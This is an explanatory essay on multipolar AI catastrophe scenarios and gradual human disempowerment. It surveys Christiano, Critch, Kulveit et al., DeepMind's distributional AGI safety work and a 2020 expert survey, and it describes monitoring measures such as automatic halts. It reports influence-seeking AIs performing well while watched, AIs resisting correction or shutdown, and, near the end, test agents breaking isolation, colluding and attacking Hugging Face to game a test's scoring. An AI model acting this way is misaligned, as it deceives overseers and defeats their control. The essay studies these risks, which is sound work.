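In one scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the things people care about. For example, an AI that a city tells to reduce reported crime could do so by preventing crimes or by making them harder to report. If similar systems ran companies, schools and ministries, official figures could keep improving while people understood less and less of what was happening and lost the ability to change it.

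Christiano did not expect these systems to start killing people soon. In the comments on his post, he wrote that developers could probably train an AI to avoid results that would look unacceptable on video. The videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, and the problem would involve facts too complicated for people to follow.

In the other scenario, training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well while people are watching. Carl Shulman compared this to natural selection in the comments. The systems cooperate until they can gain more by turning on people. Christiano thought military leaders might then find that the machines ignored their orders.

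Neither scenario requires one project to have a decisive lead. The scenario with easily measured goals also does not require any system to decide to take control. In the other scenario, many influence-seeking systems take control, rather than one.

Shulman complained that readers were taking these scenarios to be peaceful. A Vox article about the post had described people becoming irrelevant, but seemed to miss that AI systems would end up controlling the armies. Christiano agreed that control of the military was central to the influence-seeking scenario. He expected the failure to come before robots could defeat a united humanity, because people could lose control in easier ways than by losing a war. He also thought an open takeover might follow the loss of human control by only a year or so. He had focused on the period before people lost control because it was their last chance to act.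 In his scenarios people lose control gradually, but the process need not take long.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to go back. He compared AI systems to 100 billion new employees who do almost all the world's work, leaving people no other way to get it done. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would also be an AI that did not want to go back, and together the AIs could prevent it. But he did not think this was the most likely future. In 2019 his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

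### Companies that nobody can stop

Andrew Critch, who criticized pivotal acts, described a scenario in which competition causes most of the harm. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), several companies sell software that helps managers run their businesses. The software works so well that managers hand over nearly all of their work to it, and companies that refuse to do the same fall behind.

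The automated companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and robot-made goods, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they have harmed consumers. By the time people realize that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

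Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate themselves and keep up with the companies, and the ending is the same each time. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", and compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Closing one company would likewise not stop the production web, because its competitors would take its customers. Critch drops the premise that someone uses an advantage to take control. He thinks making each AI safe is valuable but probably not enough, and that societies also need to reduce the pressure to compete.

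Competition alone does not explain the ending. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate everything and produce as cheaply as it could, but it could then spend its profits on what they wanted, such as clean water. The companies in Critch's story don't do this because their real objectives came from training and are opaque. The ending therefore requires either a failure of alignment or damage that no single company has a reason to prevent.

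The second possibility is an old problem in economics. Suppose 1,000 companies can each earn their owners $10 million from a process that does $50 million of damage to the air, and the owners of all 1,000 companies share the damage equally. Each company's process costs its owners only $50,000, so every company uses it. Each company's owners then gain $10 million and lose $50 million. Governments exist partly to prevent this. In one version of Critch's story, governments fail to prevent it because countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either loosen their rules too or lose importance.

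### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to culture and the state. They think steady progress in AI could be enough for a catastrophe, so they drop the premise of a sudden surge in its abilities. Their argument also doesn't require AI systems that secretly plan to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why large institutions serve people's interests at all. People deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they think it matters more that institutions can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and about 70% of spending comes from consumers. An economy like that has to produce things people want. If AI did nearly all the work, companies could earn money by serving one another.

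Governments that live on oil revenue already show some of this. They depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might similarly have little reason to educate its people or listen to them. In culture, ideas have needed living followers, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to lose out to others. AI systems that produced and spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

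People could be richer than ever while this happened. Suppose the economy grows to 20 times its present size while the workers' share falls from 60% to 6%. Their total income would still double, from 60% of the size of today's economy to 120%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, which becomes absolute when people can't meet basic needs. AI companies would also want land and energy, and if their demand raised food and housing prices tenfold, the workers' doubled income would buy only a fifth as much food and housing as before.

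Kulveit and colleagues argue that one proposed remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They suggest monitoring disempowerment with new statistics, such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single event defines this kind of failure. Much of the prevention would therefore have to happen in society, after developers had released the systems.

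The argument is weakest on the people who own the AI. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners still have power, and a small group rules. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour would be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. This is possible, but it assumes that the owners' own AI advisers can't or won't warn them. Shulman had raised a similar doubt about Christiano's scenarios, because he thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and undo most of the harm. It looks quite plausible that most people would gradually lose power, but less plausible that everyone would, including the owners.

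*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they also all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. The longer this takes, the more likely a war, financial crisis or election is to interrupt it. But competing countries might respond to a crisis by automating faster.

### General intelligence in a network

In the scenarios so far, each AI could be highly capable by itself. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest instead that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack some general abilities but together can do almost anything.

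To write a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, then combine the results. Tomašev and colleagues expect networks like this to grow because the strongest model costs too much for most jobs, and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Common standards that let agents from different developers find and hire one another would speed up that growth. The network might become general gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks.

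This scenario drops the assumption that one project is ahead when the crucial advance occurs. The advance might not belong to any project, and it might go unnoticed because developers usually test one system at a time. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) raises the same concern using a theoretical model, in which an operator can turn a loose crowd of agents into an organized collective just by improving how they communicate. The individual agents don't change, so testing them individually would not detect the difference.

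Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone. They would keep the agents in a controlled market, with monitored connections to the outside world, automatic halts when activity becomes abnormal, and an identity that ties each agent to a legal owner. They think such a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one system.

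A network can have general abilities without having goals. The world economy, for example, makes airliners that no individual could build, but it has no goals of its own. Such a network could still cause accidents and crashes on a huge scale, as financial markets do. But some part of it would have to start acting as a unit before it could threaten humanity in the way a hostile superintelligence would.

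### What researchers thought in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked prominent researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios they found most likely. They sent the survey to 135 people in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents were to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among these explanations:

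- A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of complete world domination. The survey called this the "Superintelligence" scenario, after Bostrom's book.
- Many influence-seeking AIs turn on humanity, as in Christiano's post.
- AIs pursue easily measured goals, also as in Christiano's post.
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

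The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "something else" it was 20%. Respondents gave a single superintelligence about as much weight as each of the other named scenarios, although researchers had studied it far more. Those who doubted that a singleton would emerge could still worry about misaligned AI, and the typical respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes over or people lose influence to it.

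Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. A quarter of them gave the single superintelligence scenario 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also weren't very sure of their answers, reporting a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate of the single-superintelligence scenario's probability since they began working in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents had not necessarily rejected a fast takeoff. They may just have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

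The survey gives only the relative likelihood of the scenarios. Someone who saw a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and gave a single superintelligence 12% of that, would put the overall probability of the superintelligence scenario at 1.2%. The survey's definition of catastrophe was also very broad. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader pointed out that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AGI would have prevented, had one existed. Clarke and colleagues had intended to include such cases but had not made this clear to respondents.

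The answers also predate Critch's story, the work on gradual disempowerment and, by more than two years, the release of ChatGPT. They show that the single-system scenario had lost its special position among specialists by 2020, but not what specialists believe in 2026.

### A stage on the way to one?

A world of many AIs might still become a singleton. Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, argued that AI companies would tend to merge. Human organizations become less efficient as they grow, partly because their members have different aims and struggle to coordinate. AIs could avoid this by combining their goals or becoming copies of one another. Some countries might forbid such mergers, but others would allow them to compete economically. One AI might come to run a whole country's economy, gain a decisive advantage over humanity and then turn against it.

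Christiano replied that this would make his scenarios worse but would not change their broad outline. The AIs would also have to verify one another's goals before merging, which may be difficult if each has a reason to lie.

If a world of many powers had a constant 1% chance each year of becoming a singleton, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the risk might fall if the powers learned to keep one another in check. Shulman could imagine a lasting mixture of states controlled by AI and states controlled by humans. In his example, AI systems seize control of the United States and China, but Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control, and all three states survive.

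The safeguards could help a singleton to form. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one collective of agents might outcompete the rest of a market and use its resources to resist correction, so they want limits on how much power any collective can gain. But those limits need an enforcement system, and a person or group of AIs that captured it could disable it or use it as a weapon.

Whether a singleton eventually forms matters less to people than whether they lose control before it does. If they have already lost control to many AI systems, a later contest may decide only which AI rules. Aligning the eventual winner would then come too late, so safety work would need to prevent the earlier failures.

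The single-system scenario also persists in recent work. *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, has two leading AI powers for much of the story. In its ending without a slowdown, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to design a single successor that replaces them both. People think the successor will keep the peace, but it later kills them.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, stays closer to the original singleton scenario. It argues that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The argument does not strictly need a singleton, because several hostile superintelligences could be just as deadly, but the book illustrates it with a story about one AI, called Sable, that escapes from the company that made it.

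### What counts as one agent?

Suppose four companies each run a million copies of their own model. Counting companies or computers would not show how many agents there are, because the copies could amount to four million agents, four, or one, depending on how they treat one another.

People already treat some groups as agents. A corporation can sign contracts, make plans and keep going after all its original staff have left. Tomašev and colleagues expect some AI agents to form groups like this. Copies of one model might do so more easily than people, because they can exchange information very quickly and may have the same goals. Under an informal test Critch offers, a process that runs on many agents could count as an agent itself if it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. He prefers not to call such a process an agent, because he is arguing that a process can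 be dangerous without being one.

The most important factor in takeover scenarios is whether the AIs in a group will act together against outsiders, even when some could do better by defecting. Two copies of a model may compete for the same computer if each wants to finish its own task, while different models may cooperate if they need the same thing. Bostrom's definition of a singleton can include a group with shared values, so a stable bloc of AIs could qualify even if no member controlled the others.

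Copies can also fail together without coordinating. Suppose a reviewer misses one harmful plan in ten. Three independent reviewers would all miss only one in 1,000 (0.1³), but three copies with the same blind spot would still miss one in ten. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that an overseer can't easily tell this shared error from real agreement, because every copy confidently approves the same mistake.

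An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence that AI agents can form a bloc unprompted. During OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organization METR investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored.

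The agents ran on more than one model, so they were not all copies of one system. They divided up the work and developed rules for stopping or vetoing actions. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of the work on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it directly or indirectly. It was also the chosen successor of the agent that had set up the main message board, so the group's organization did not depend entirely on its founder.

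Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances and had little to lose, which weakens the case that they acted out of loyalty to the group. Many of the agents had also received impossible tasks by accident, which gave them a common reason to look for a way to cheat. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader commenting on the piece suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks.

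METR's evidence is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked a small part of the relevant records, and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the rest, though they describe those systems as often unreliable. The incident shows that hundreds of agents running on different models can organize themselves through a channel their developer did not intend, but not that the agents shared any goal beyond the test.

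Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the group, and activity on the message board fell sharply after many members' runs ended. A bloc that sought control of the world would have to hold together while people tried to shut it down and while its members could gain by leaving.
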